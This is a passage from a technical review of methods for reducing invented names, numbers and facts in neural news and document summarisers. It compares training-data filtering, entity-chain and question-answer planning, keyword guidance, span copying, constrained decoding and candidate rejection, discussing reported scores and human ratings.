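| Filtered data and JAENS | 99.0% | 78.5% | 43.4 |

Filtering cut the number of unmatched names from 64 to 18 per thousand, with almost no loss in ROUGE. JAENS cut it to 10, but ROUGE-1 fell by another two points, which Nan and colleagues attributed to the more complicated decoding. They did not test JAENS on unfiltered data, so we cannot tell from these results whether listing names would have helped without the filter. On CNN/DailyMail, the filter raised the share of names with a match from 99.4% to 99.9%.

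Some of the gain comes from leaving details out. One summary compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK, which the article never mentioned. After filtering, the model wrote that a taste for coffee may be in our DNA, without naming any country. Another summary introduced a footballer as "Wales midfielder Becky Lawrence". After filtering, the summary was in the first person, as if the player had written it, and did not name her.

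Nan and colleagues also filtered the test set, because an unsupported name in a reference could make an invented name look correct. This precaution makes sense for measures that compare a summary with its reference, but precision-source compares the summary with the article and does not need it. Because of the filtering, the 98.2% applies only to the two-thirds of XSum articles whose references need no outside names. The harder items in the FROST experiments suggest that precision is lower on the remaining articles. On those items, filtering raised the entity precision of PEGASUS without planning from 0.361 to 0.501, so about half of its entities were still unsupported.

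The two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Nan and colleagues also scored a PEGASUS model trained on XSum and found a match for about 93% of its names, while FROST's count gave 0.800 on its easier items. FROST's count includes dates and numbers, and its filter was much stricter, keeping 62,700 training pairs where Nan and colleagues' filter kept 135,000.

Rehman, Mandal and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucination Reduction in Long Input Text Summarization*, repeated the filtering and JAENS experiments on medical papers from PubMed, using each paper's abstract as the reference. Filtering again raised precision-source, the main measure, from 93.4% to 96.0%, but adding JAENS lowered it to 92.2%, below the unmodified model's score. ROUGE-1 fell from 35.1 to 33.2 with filtering and to 30.2 with JAENS added, and the match with the reference's entities did not improve.

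The study was small, with 2,000 training papers before filtering and 236 test papers after it. Its tagger also marked as entities many phrases that the researchers considered unimportant. Tagging abstracts of several sentences this way produces long, cluttered lists, which may be why JAENS did so badly. Filtering cut the average training abstract from 7.3 sentences to 4.3, a side effect that hardly arises with news. One abstract, for example, kept two of its five sentences.

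### Deleting entries from the plan

A FROST model writes its plan before its summary, so a program can edit the plan before the model continues from it. Narayan and colleagues called this drop-prompt. The model first produces a chain and a summary as usual. The program then looks up each entry of the chain in the source and deletes any entry, or part of an entry, that it cannot find. It gives the shortened chain to the decoder as the start of its output, and the decoder continues with a new summary.

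On the easier items, this raised entity precision from 0.751 to 0.943, while ROUGE-1 barely changed, from 45.1 to 45.0. On the harder items, precision rose from 0.357 to 0.746 and ROUGE-1 fell from 49.0 to 44.9. A drop is expected when the references contain unsupported names.

A large rise in entity precision was almost guaranteed, since the deletion applies much the same test as the score. More surprisingly, a quarter of the entities on the harder items were still unsupported, even though the program had just removed every unsupported entry from the plan. The decoder must have added most of them itself. It usually follows the plan more closely. When given the chain from the reference summary (oracle guidance), it produced summaries whose entities matched the reference's with an F1 score of about 98%. A likely explanation is that the model keeps to a complete chain but fills the gaps in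 a shortened one, because it has learned that certain stories include a name or a number.

A football story shows what the deletion can and cannot remove. The reference reports that Walsall have signed the defender Luke Leahy from Falkirk on a two-year contract. PEGASUS without a plan called him Paddy Leahy and gave him a three-year deal. The FROST model planned "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two", and wrote:

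> Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal.

The source contains neither "Liam" nor "two". With both deleted, the chain became "Walsall, Falkirk, Leahy", and the new summary was:

> Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer.

The wrong first name is gone, and the contract length, which happened to be right, has been replaced by a new claim, "on a free transfer". This phrase contains no name, date or number, so neither the deletion program nor the entity count checks it. The models trained on filtered data produced summaries saying the same player had moved "for an undisclosed fee". The two claims contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong, yet both versions could have perfect entity precision.

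The filtered models also kept producing invented first names. Without drop-prompt, their summaries gave the player Leahy the first names Declan, Paddy and Conor. Nan and colleagues' matching rule would accept all three names because the surname is in the source, whereas drop-prompt can delete "Conor" and keep "Leahy".

A plan that contains only real entities can also lead to a false sentence. Narayan and colleagues edited the chain for a story in which Lord Browne, the former head of BP, warned about the costs of oil companies. They wanted to show that changing the chain changes the summary's focus. Given the chain "Brent Crude, Unions", the model produced a warning about costs "according to the former chief executive of the Unions". It had attached Browne's old job to the only organisation in the chain.

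### What human raters noticed

Narayan and colleagues had people judge the summaries of 50 documents from each part of the test set. Three annotators graded each summary from 1, fully unfaithful, to 5, fully faithful, with 3 meaning about half and half. If they chose a middle grade, they had to specify what was wrong. The planned systems in this table had chains in both pretraining and fine-tuning:

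| Training data | System | Entity precision, easier items | Human rating, easier items | Entity precision, harder items | Human rating, harder items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No plan | 0.800 | 4.20 | 0.361 | 3.15 |
| All | Plan | 0.751 | 4.13 | 0.357 | 3.31 |
| All | Plan with deletions | 0.943 | 4.09 | 0.746 | 3.53 |
| Filtered | No plan | 0.887 | 4.39 | 0.501 | 3.37 |
| Filtered | Plan | 0.806 | 4.19 | 0.491 | 3.55 |
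| Filtered | Plan with deletions | 0.943 | 4.41 | 0.826 | 3.85 |

Deletion did not improve the human ratings for every combination of training data and test items, although the paper reports that it did. With all the training data, the rating on the easier items fell from 4.13 to 4.09, a difference that means very little.

Narayan and colleagues compared every pair of systems using an analysis of variance followed by Tukey's test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons, and required p < 0.01. On the easier items, no two systems differed significantly in the raters' scores for faithfulness or overall quality, even though entity precision had risen from 0.751 to 0.943. Most summaries already scored above 4, which left little room for improvement, and people tend to accept a summary that is mostly right. Claims like "on a free transfer" may also have replaced some of the deleted entities,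 leaving the summaries about as faithful as before.

On the harder items, the combination of filtered data, planning and deletion was rated 3.85, significantly higher than the baseline's 3.15 and also higher than the 3.37 for filtered data without a plan. The second comparison matters more for judging the value of a plan, since both systems learned from the same clean references. Overall quality also improved significantly, from 2.93 for the baseline to 3.46.

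The combination was not significantly better than planning with filtered data (3.55) or planning with deletion (3.53). No other differences on the harder items were significant either, so deletion without filtering was not shown to be better than the baseline. With 50 documents, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The ratings support using all three measures together, but are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

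### Plans made of questions and answers

A model given only a list of names can still connect them wrongly. *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) replaced the list with question-answer pairs. A plan for the warehouse story might contain "How many guards died in the fire? Two" and "What had the warehouse failed? A safety inspection". The first pair leaves far less room for error than the word "two" alone.

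To create plans for training, a program generates a question for every name and noun phrase in the reference, with that name or phrase as the answer. Another model then answers each question, and the program discards the question-answer pair if the two answers differ. For a text about the Shelby Mustang, one candidate gave 1970 as the final year that Shelby American built the car. The right answer was 1968, since Ford had taken over by then, so the program discarded that pair. The program then splits the reference into small claims and keeps at most one pair for each, choosing pairs that overlap as little as possible. In the Mustang example, 4 of the 18 candidates remained.

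The researchers compared three ways of using such plans. In one, the model writes all the pairs and then the summary. In another, it writes only the answers before the summary, which is close to an entity chain. The last alternates, with the model writing the pairs for one sentence, then the sentence, then the pairs for the next. They fine-tuned LongT5, a model for long inputs, on answers to search queries (AQuaMuSe), opening sections of Wikipedia articles (WikiCatSum) and summaries of television episodes (SummScreen). An entailment classifier then estimated the percentage of summary sentences that the source supports:

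| | Search answers | Wikipedia openings | Television episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 |
| Answers only | 83.4 | 52.1 | 9.6 |
| All pairs, then the summary | 83.6 | 60.6 | 8.5 |
| Pairs sentence by sentence | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 |
| Sentence by sentence, unanswerable pairs deleted | 85.5 | 66.6 | 24.1 |

Here planning helped without any deletion, at least by this measure. On the Wikipedia task, question-answer pairs beat having no plan, while bare answers did worse than no plan. One television summary shows how bare answers can lead to errors. For an episode about a man who has eaten himself to death, the answers-only model wrote that the investigation "leads to Jackpot's pretzels as the killer". Aunt Jackpot's Pretzels is a restaurant, and the sentence-by-sentence model correctly wrote that the man had been eating there.

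Planning one sentence at a time gave the most faithful summaries. FROST had done better by planning everything at the start, but that comparison measured ROUGE and the choice of entities, and its summaries were short. Sentence-by-sentence planning lowered ROUGE in this study too, from 61.4 to 56.5 on search answers and from 31.2 to 29.9 on television episodes.

Deleting pairs that the source could not answer had a smaller effect than drop-prompt had on entity precision. Limiting the model to one pair per sentence, without checking any pair against the source, produced scores about as high as deletion did (85.7, 65.4 and 24.8), so simpler sentences may explain much of the gain from deletion. The classifier may also give simpler sentences higher scores, because it splits a long source into pieces and takes the best score from any one piece. A true sentence that combines facts from two scenes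 can therefore fail. The study's human raters judged the quality of the summaries and how closely they followed their plans, but not whether the source supported them.

People can edit a plan of this kind by hand, as they can an entity chain. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) turned the method into a web application where users can read the questions and answers used to plan a summary, change them and get a new summary.

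### Tests on newer models

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and attempts to apply the idea to newer ones have had mixed results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise scientific papers for the general public. On a collection of science news, its summaries scored 64.1 on the entailment measure SummaC without a plan and 72.4 with a plan made of question-answer pairs. On two other collections, the gain was about two points. Their own method plans only questions that call for an explanation, such as how the cerebellum adjusts the timing of movements, and it scored about the same as the pairs or slightly higher. SummaC is a doubtful guide here, since the human-written summaries scored only 45 on the science news, mainly because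 good explanations for lay readers add background that the source paper leaves out.

Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, found no clear benefit from planning. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on short stories and television transcripts. Some versions planned with question-answer pairs, some with a list of the main events, and some with both. Two of the authors split the summaries of five short stories into claims and checked each against the story. The stories supported 75% of the claims in summaries written without a plan, compared with 68% to 78% for the various types of plan.

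Five stories are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the annotators could trace errors to the plans. When the model listed events before writing the summary, more than 90% of the planned events appeared in the summary, so it was following its plans. The plans contained invented material about as often as the summaries did. Some were also so long that they left little room for the summary.

To test how much a good plan would help, Grenander and colleagues replaced the model's event lists with oracle lists, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, had written from the reference summaries. A separate check of such lists found 98% of their entries faithful to the reference. The share of supported claims in the new summaries rose to 85%. The remaining errors came largely from the writing stage, where the model would follow its plan for a while and then start inventing facts.

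Larger models can plan from a prompt, with no special training. In Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, the plan is a set of 30 important sentences that the model picks from a long document. Writing the plan and the summary in one pass gave uneven results on US government reports. With Qwen3-8B, the SummaC score fell from 48.0 without a plan to 46.5. When the researchers instead fed the chosen sentences back to the model along with the document in a second step, the score rose to 65.7. All three models tested scored highest on SummaC with this two-step version. Scores on a second measure, which checks individual facts, were less consistent and fell slightly for the largest model.

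Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, report less encouraging results for two-step methods. They tested eight prompting strategies with GPT-4.1 on eight datasets. Writing a short plan first, or generating questions and answers first, led to lower scores than simply asking for a summary on AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency with the source. Human raters also compared five of the systems. They gave the lowest faithfulness rating, 3.98 out of 5, to the one that extracted important sentences and then wrote from them, and it also left out the most. In one case, it summarised instructions for cutting vegetables into thin sticks but omitted the final cut, because that step was missing from the extracted sentences.

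## Can extracted entities be fed in, copied or forced into the summary?

A separate program, rather than the model that writes the summary, can choose the entities, and researchers have found several ways to get its choices into the summary. These methods added supported names fairly easily but did much less to keep out unsupported ones. The largest reductions in unsupported names came from rejecting finished summaries that contained them.

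### Guidance beside the source

The simplest approach gives the summariser the extracted words as extra input. *CTRLsum* (He, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) puts keywords in front of the source, so the input for the warehouse story might begin "Marlow Bay, warehouse, guards, inspection". To make keywords for training, a program finds the source sentences that overlap most with the reference summary, keeps the words they share with it, and drops duplicates and common words such as "the". The name Ruth Adeyemi never becomes a keyword because it isn't in the source, but it is in the reference, so the model still learns to write it. For a new source, a tagger trained on these keywords picks the keywords, or users supply their own.

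The model relied so heavily on its keywords that it rarely used words that weren't in the source. He et al. therefore removed some keywords at random during training. This restored some rewording, but it also trained the model to treat its keyword list as usually incomplete.

The guidance steered the content well. When He and colleagues requested every entity in 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, one at a time, the requested entity appeared in about 95% of the summaries, while BART without guidance mentioned 29% of the same entities. For an article about an attack on an Iraqi oil refinery, a request for the militia Hasd Al-Shaabi produced a summary that listed the units sent as reinforcements, including the militia's own regiment. But *PromptSum* (2023) found that when several entities were requested at once, CTRLsum quickly lost the ability to include them all as the number grew.

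The effect on faithfulness was too small to detect. Most of the three crowdworkers judging each summary said the article supported it for 98% of BART's summaries, 99% of CTRLsum's when the requested entity was in the reference, and 100% of CTRLsum's when it was a minor one. Differences of one or two points mean very little, and BART had left almost no room for improvement. In a separate test, raters gave both systems 4.6 out of 5 for consistency with the source. Oracle keywords raised ROUGE-1 from 45.7 to 64.7, but the rating stayed at 4.6. He and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may be unreliable judges, and they did not test XSum, where invented facts are much more common.

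An earlier system, SENECA, described in *An Entity-Driven Framework for Abstractive Summarization* (Sharma, Huang and colleagues, 2019), uses entities to choose which sentences to summarise. A program first groups all the mentions of an entity, so that "Dana Whitlock" and "a former manager" count as one. The system keeps the six most frequently mentioned entities and any that appear in the first three sentences. One network uses these entities to select important sentences, and a second rewrites only those sentences.

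Their paper cites the problem of unfaithful summaries as part of its motivation, but the experiments measured ROUGE and coherence, not faithfulness, and people rated the summaries for informativeness, grammar and coherence. Without the entities, ROUGE-1 fell from 41.5 to 38.2 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.9 to 47.0 on New York Times articles. The entities evidently help the system find the right sentences, but it is unknown whether they also reduce invention. A model given only a few sentences has less material to mix up, but it may also lack the context it needs.

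Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) built *GSum*, a framework that accepts several kinds of guidance in addition to the source text, and they report that it produces more faithful summaries. Its ROUGE scores were highest when the guidance consisted of highlighted sentences. Sentences state what happened as well as who was involved, so this result is weak evidence that lists of names would help.

### Guidance in the input or in the decoder

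CTRLsum's keywords are part of the input, whereas FROST's entity chain is the start of the decoder's own output. Narayan and colleagues compared the two positions using oracle chains, which list the entities of the reference summary. They fine-tuned PEGASUS with the chain either before or after the source, and compared the results with a FROST model that continued from the same chain:

| Position of the chain | ROUGE-1, XSum | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail |
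|---|---|---|
| No chain (PEGASUS) | 47.56 | 44.05 |
| In the input, after the source | 56.58 | 56.46 |
| In the input, before the source | 57.60 | 61.66 |
| In the decoder (FROST) | 58.24 | 61.85 |

The decoder did better, but only by 0.64 points on XSum and 0.19 on CNN/DailyMail. That advantage may be due to pretraining, which included chains for the FROST model but not for the other two. Position within the input made a bigger difference on CNN/DailyMail, where a chain placed after the source scored five points lower than one placed before it. Truncation could explain this, because the researchers cut inputs off at 1,024 tokens, and a long article might have pushed the chain past that limit.

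The comparison cannot show which position works better with an imperfect list. Every chain perfectly matched the reference, so on XSum the chains often included names that are not in the source. The researchers did not score these summaries for faithfulness. With the chain before the source, the model followed it about as closely as FROST did, so both would probably include a false entry in the summary.

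A fair test would give both models the same automatically extracted list, errors included, and check the summaries against the source. Narayan and colleagues did not run one, because the input-side models would have needed a separate program to generate the chains. They compared FROST with CTRLsum, with each system producing its own guidance. On CNN/DailyMail, CTRLsum scored higher on ROUGE-1 (45.65 against 45.11), while FROST matched more of the reference's entities (an F1 score of 53.2 against 51.7). But the two systems differ in their underlying models and type of guidance, as well as in where the guidance is placed.

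### Asking for a faithful summary

A control code can specify how faithful a summary should be without specifying which entities to use. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control*, Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) computed the entity precision of every reference summary in the training data. They divided the training pairs into three groups of roughly equal size and put a code for low, medium or high precision before each source. The reference that quotes Mayor Ruth Adeyemi would get one of the lower codes, because only one of its two names is in the source. The model can then learn to associate unsupported names with the lower codes, and it is always given the high code when summarising new text.

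This keeps all the training data, unlike Nan and colleagues' filter. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on XSum:

| | Entity precision | FEQA score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 54.1 | 22.5 | 44.8 |
| BART with filtered training data | 70.5 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| BART with the high code | 59.4 | 26.5 | 43.8 |

The code improved entity precision about a third as much as the filter did, and lowered ROUGE by less. The two scored almost the same on *FEQA*'s question-answering measure, so the filter's advantage in names did not extend to the facts that the questions tested.

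Nan and colleagues got much higher precision for BART, but they used easier articles and counted more leniently, so only comparisons within a single study are informative.

The code is also a weak control. The same model scored 51.3% with the low code, 53.5% with the medium code and 59.4% with the high one. Even with the high code, which asks for the most faithful output, it wrote unsupported names about 40% of the time. One of the errors that motivated the work came from plain BART, which described a teenage science competition streamed on YouTube as being "on the internet education site Gumtree".

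Four expert annotators read summaries of 50 XSum articles and judged 15% of BART's summaries faithful, compared with 28% for the version with the code. Extrinsic hallucinations fell from 54% of summaries to 41%, while intrinsic ones barely changed, from 39% to 37%. One would expect this, since the codes reflect only whether a name occurs in the source. Both systems used about the same number of entities on average, so the improvement did not come from naming fewer things. The annotators did not rate the filtered model, so we can't tell from this study whether readers would find it more faithful than the version with the code.

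An entity score can also serve as a reward during training. *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index* (2025) describes a summariser for meeting transcripts trained this way. A program scores the entities in each summary, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The score rose consistently, but the training was designed to raise it. The paper also reports that a qualitative analysis found far fewer invented entities.

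### Copying whole names

A summariser that writes one token at a time can start with a real name and finish with an invented one, as in "Zac Goldwin". Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, let the decoder copy an entire name in one step. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, *g*, and another for every entity in the source, *c*. A further component, the copy gate, produces a number *p* between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the next item is to be a copied entity. The final probabilities are:

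P = softmax([(1 − p) × g, p × c])

The softmax function turns the combined list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. "Dana Whitlock" is a single item on that list, so copying it cannot produce "Dana Harris".

The model can still build any name from its vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues describe an article that mentioned a football captain only as "Anderson". BART's summary called him Gary Anderson, although his first name was Steven. A model with SpanCopy could make the same mistake by generating "Gary" from the vocabulary and then copying "Anderson".

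Xiao and Carenini added the mechanism to PEGASUS and measured its effect on entity precision, shown here as a percentage:

| | PEGASUS | With SpanCopy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 89.9 | 91.9 |
| XSum | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| PubMed medical papers | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| arXiv scientific papers | 52.7 | 56.9 |

The paper's introduction gives the average gain as 2.28 points, while its results section gives 2.13. The second figure seems to include a gain from the wrong arXiv experiment, and the scores in the table above give an average gain of about 2.2. The paper also reports almost no change in salience, with average ROUGE down 0.06 and the F1 score for the reference's entities down 0.04. Correcting the same error makes those losses about 0.1 and 0.5, which are still small.

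The gain on XSum was only 0.7 points, but it was 7 points, from 77.3% to 84.3%, when Xiao and Carenini trained and tested on the XSum pairs whose references contain no unsupported entities. SpanCopy probably needs clean references because it cannot copy a name that is missing from the source. When a reference contains such a name, the model has to learn to generate it from the vocabulary, which copying is supposed to replace.

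One of Xiao and Carenini's examples is an article about Americans stranded in Yemen. PEGASUS began its summary with the CNN correspondent Ivan Watson, whom the article never mentions. They suggest that the model had learned to associate him with Yemen from other articles in the training data. The SpanCopy summary covered only the stranded Americans and the official view that an evacuation was too dangerous.

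In another example, copying put a name from the source where it made no sense. In a summary of an article about a campaign to keep a statue of a Royal Marine in Portsmouth, a version of SpanCopy with an extra component for judging which entities matter described the marine as "marching across the Falklands during the Falklands War Memorial". The memorial's name is in the source, so entity precision counts it as correct. The study had no human ratings of faithfulness, which might have shown how often such errors occurred.

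### Requiring a name and forbidding others

The methods so far make supported names more likely to appear in the summary but don't guarantee that any will. In *Constrained Abstractive Summarization*, Mao, Ren and colleagues (2020) forced the model to include required phrases as it wrote. Summarisers commonly use beam search, which develops several partial summaries in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Mao and colleagues reserved places in the search for partial summaries that already contained some of the required phrases, and did not let a summary end until it contained them all. The technique does not require retraining the summariser.

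A separate program extracted up to three key phrases from the source. Mao and colleagues required a phrase to appear in the summary only if the ordinary summary had left it out.

This guarantees that certain names will be present, but preventing invention means keeping other names out. Let E(d) be the set of entities in the source, E(s) the set in the summary, and R the required set. The two conditions are:

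- Required names: R ⊆ E(s), so every required entity is in the summary.
- No invented names: E(s) ⊆ E(d), so every entity in the summary is in the source.

Neither condition implies the other. If R contains only Marlow Bay, the summary "Marlow Bay mayor Peter Harris said the warehouse had failed an inspection" meets the first condition because it includes Marlow Bay, but breaks the second because it adds Peter Harris. "The warehouse had failed an inspection" breaks the first and meets the second because it contains no names. Requiring the names in R can improve coverage, but only prohibiting other names directly addresses invented ones.

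A required word can still help indirectly by replacing a wrong one. In a story about rare spiders in a Cardiff garden, the BERTSum model that Mao and colleagues used wrote about "a man from carmarthenshire". When they required "cardiff", it wrote about a man from Cardiff instead. In a story about an assault, requiring "three" corrected the number of attackers from two. The paper lists this as changing the summary from inconsistent to consistent, but the new version still places the attack in Glasgow, where the reference summary has Edinburgh.

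Requiring a word in the summary can also cause the model to invent facts. One article was about a planned visit to Australia by Prince Charles and his wife Camilla, the Duchess of Cornwall. The ordinary summary called her by her title, so the program required "camilla" as well. The model did not connect the name with the duchess, and wrote that the couple would travel "for the first time since their son camilla was born in november". In another story, the model added the required word "britannia" after the end of the sentence.

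Three annotators compared the constrained and ordinary summaries of 50 articles. They considered the constrained version better in 34% of cases, similar in 52% and worse in 14%. Mao and colleagues present this as an improvement in factual consistency, but they also told annotators to rate a summary as better if it added information supported by the reference. Some of the 34% may therefore reflect better coverage. An automatic score of how well the source supports the summary rose from 89.1 to 94.0 on CNN/DailyMail, but only from 72.3 to 73.0 on XSum.

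They also simulated a human editor by requiring the model to include entities from the reference summary that its ordinary summary had missed. On XSum, this raised ROUGE-1 from 38.9 to 46.9. When they used only the missed entities that were also in the source, ROUGE-1 rose to 40.8. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the model entities that were not in the article.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Controllable Abstractive Sentence Summarization with Guiding Entities*, guaranteed that a chosen entity would appear in the summary by generating the sentence outwards from it. One network writes leftwards from the entity to the beginning of the sentence. A second network takes that text as input and continues to the right. Starting from "Marlow Bay", the first might write "Two guards die in" and the second "warehouse fire". For a real article about Sonia Sotomayor joining the US Supreme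 Court, the system produced "Sotomayor becomes first Hispanic woman in U.S. Supreme Court".

Only the starting entity is certain to appear. The network also receives the other selected entities but may leave them out, and either half of the sentence can contain an invented name. Zheng and colleagues did not test for invented names. Their raters scored 30 summaries for informativeness, grammar and coherence, and gave the system the highest informativeness score among the machine summaries. The paper says that entities may make summaries more faithful to the article, based on a measure of missing and superfluous content. But that measure compares the summary with the reference, so it doesn't show whether the article supports either.

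### Rejecting summaries with unsupported names

A prohibition is easier to apply after the summaries are written. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) used BART to generate 77 candidate summaries of each article, with different ways of choosing the next word. They then calculated each candidate's entity risk, which is 100% minus its entity precision, counting quantities as entities.

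The system keeps the candidate summaries with the lowest risk, then selects the one to which BART assigns the highest probability. If 50 of the 77 candidates for the warehouse fire story name a mayor, the system can choose from the other 27.

Annotators checked 290 entities in 50 machine summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles to test whether the risk score was a sensible guide. Of the entities not in the source, 71% were hallucinations. A reader could infer the other 29% from the article, as with "USA" when the article mentions New York, so rejecting every entity missing from the source would remove some legitimate ones. Of the entities in the source, about 10% were used incorrectly, and the risk score cannot detect those.

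On XSum, the effect on unsupported names was large:

| | Average entity risk | Summaries with an unsupported entity | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 27.7% | 52.5% | 45.3 |
| Most probable of the 77 candidates | 31.1% | 61.2% | 40.3 |
| Lowest-risk candidate | 6.9% | 21.5% | 40.2 |

This lowered ROUGE by five points, of which avoiding unsupported names accounted for only about 0.1. The rest of the loss also occurred when the researchers took the most probable of the 77 candidates without considering risk, so the problem seems to be how they generated or ranked the candidates. On CNN/DailyMail, ordinary beam search already had a risk of only 0.5%, and selection reduced it almost to zero.

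Selection is limited to the summaries the model has written. For about a fifth of the XSum articles, all 77 candidates apparently contained unsupported entities, since the system would otherwise have chosen one that didn't. Producing 77 summaries per article also takes much more computation than producing one.

Two annotators then checked whether the entities in summaries of ten XSum articles were used correctly. One judged 49% correct with beam search and 60% with selection, while the other judged 61% correct with both. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on 49% and 62%. Ten articles are too few for a reliable estimate, but 62% is low for a method that leaves so few unsupported names. If these articles were typical, most of the remaining errors were false statements that used names from the source.

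## Do relations and events constrain a summary better than names do?

Relation triples seem to reduce errors in which a summary connects real people and facts wrongly. There is much less evidence that they stop a summariser from inventing things, and in one study invented content became more common. Few studies of event records have measured unsupported content, and the most thorough one had mixed results.

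The argument for guiding summaries with relations and events is that a list of names doesn't show who did what to whom. Zhang, Niu and Wei (2021), in *Fine-grained Factual Consistency Assessment for Abstractive Summarization Models*, print a machine summary of a CNN story about a Palestinian teenager whose name was on an Israeli memorial. His father, Hussein Abu Khdeir, objected to seeing it among the names of soldiers, while Almagor, an organisation for victims of terror, objected because it did not consider the teenager a terror victim. In the summary, the father says that his son was "not a terror victim". The father's name appears in the source, so an entity chain containing it would have fitted this false sentence as well as a true one.

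### What each kind of guidance can rule out

Suppose that a source contains this sentence:

> On Wednesday, Sergeant Omar Reyes arrested Dana Whitlock over the fire that killed two guards on Tuesday.

An extraction program could turn it into three kinds of guidance:

| Guidance | Content |
|---|---|
| Names, dates and numbers | Wednesday, Omar Reyes, Dana Whitlock, two, Tuesday |
| Relation triples | (Omar Reyes, arrested, Dana Whitlock); (fire, killed, two guards) |
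| Event records | Arrest: trigger "arrested", officer Omar Reyes, suspect Dana Whitlock, time Wednesday. Death: trigger "killed", cause fire, victims two guards, time Tuesday |

Each kind conflicts with different errors:

| False claim in the summary | Conflicts with the names? | Conflicts with the triples? | Conflicts with the event records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Harris arrested Dana Whitlock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
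| Dana Whitlock arrested Omar Reyes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Omar Reyes arrested Dana Whitlock on Tuesday | No | No | Yes |
| Dana Whitlock has confessed | No | No | No |

A triple normally links only two things, so it leaves out the day of the arrest. No list, triple or record mentions a confession, so the confession contradicts none of them. Only a rule against reporting anything beyond the guidance would exclude it, and none of the neural systems below has such a rule. They add the guidance to the model's input and rely on the model to follow it.

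More detailed guidance also gives the extraction program more to get wrong. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model*, a survey by Li, Han and colleagues (2025), describes several difficulties. A trigger may be split, as in "set ... off", or one event may sit inside another, as in "the announcement of a merger". A participant may appear only as a pronoun in a different sentence, and one person may fill two roles. The survey argues that event records are still worth extracting in the age of large language models, because their fixed slots limit what a model can write and give a program something to check. For example, a rule that a victim must be a person would reject a record that lists the warehouse as the victim, but it would accept one in which two people had swapped roles.

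### Facts as a second input

In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) say they were the first to explore faithfulness in abstractive summarisation. Their system, FTSum, turns the opening sentence of a news article into a headline, cutting it from an average of about 31 words to about eight.

FTSum first runs an open information extraction program, which finds relation triples without a fixed list of relations. The program often returns several versions of one fact. From "I saw a cat sitting on the desk", it extracts three overlapping triples, and FTSum keeps only the fullest, rewritten as the short sentence "I saw cat sitting on desk". The program found no triples in about 15% of the sentences, so Cao and colleagues added a dependency parser, which marks grammatical links such as those between a verb and its subject or object. From one such sentence, the parser recovered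 "taiwan share prices opened lower tuesday". Even with both tools, 4% of sentences had no extracted facts.

One encoder then reads the original sentence and another reads the facts. Before writing each word, the decoder weights the words of each input by their relevance to the next word, a technique called attention. This produces two vectors (lists of numbers), one summarising the sentence and one summarising the facts. A small network called a gate combines them:

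c = g × c(sentence) + (1 − g) × c(facts)

The network computes a separate gate value *g*, between 0 and 1, for each position in the vectors. After training, *g* averaged 0.415, so the facts had somewhat more influence than the sentence. The gate also learned to discount poor guidance. Among the 100 cases in which the sentence received the most weight, ten had no extracted facts and nearly 60 had facts containing a placeholder for an unknown word.

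In one source sentence, the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims was postponed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a scheme to return refugees to their homes. A standard model without the extracted facts attached each verb to a nearby noun, so in its summary the Muslims had postponed something and the agency had pulled out of Bosnia. FTSum was given extracted facts, including "repatriation was postponed friday", and generated "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed", the exact published headline.

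To measure faithfulness, Cao and colleagues read the summaries of 100 randomly chosen sentences:

| | Faithful | Fake | Too incomplete to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extracted facts | 68 | 27 | 5 |
| FTSum | 87 | 6 | 7 |

The paper describes the baseline rate as nearly 30% and the reduction as 80%; the exact figures are 27% and 78%. A reduction this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers judged their own system, and the paper does not mention hiding which system wrote each summary.

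The task also suited this method unusually well. The source is a single sentence, so one extracted fact, such as a percentage rise in a country's share prices, can be almost the whole headline. In this study, the 30% figure came from 27 headlines written by one early neural model, but later papers often cite it as if it applied to abstractive summarisers in general. Zhang, Niu and Wei do this, citing this study and one other.

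### Joining the facts into a graph

FTSum encodes each fact separately, resetting its encoder at the start of each one. If one fact is that Omar Reyes arrested Dana Whitlock and another is that Whitlock managed the warehouse, nothing in the encoding of the facts connects them. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) identifies this difficulty with interactions between entities as the weakness that later systems tried to fix by joining the facts into a graph.

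*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2020) presents one such system, ASGARD. It extracts triples from the whole article and makes each subject, relation and object a node, linking subject to relation and relation to object. A separate program identifies mentions of the same entity, so "Dana Whitlock" and "she" share a node. The graph encoder then updates each node using a weighted average of its neighbours. After one update, Whitlock's node carries information about "arrested", and after two, also about Reyes. The decoder attends to both the article and the graph as it writes the summary.

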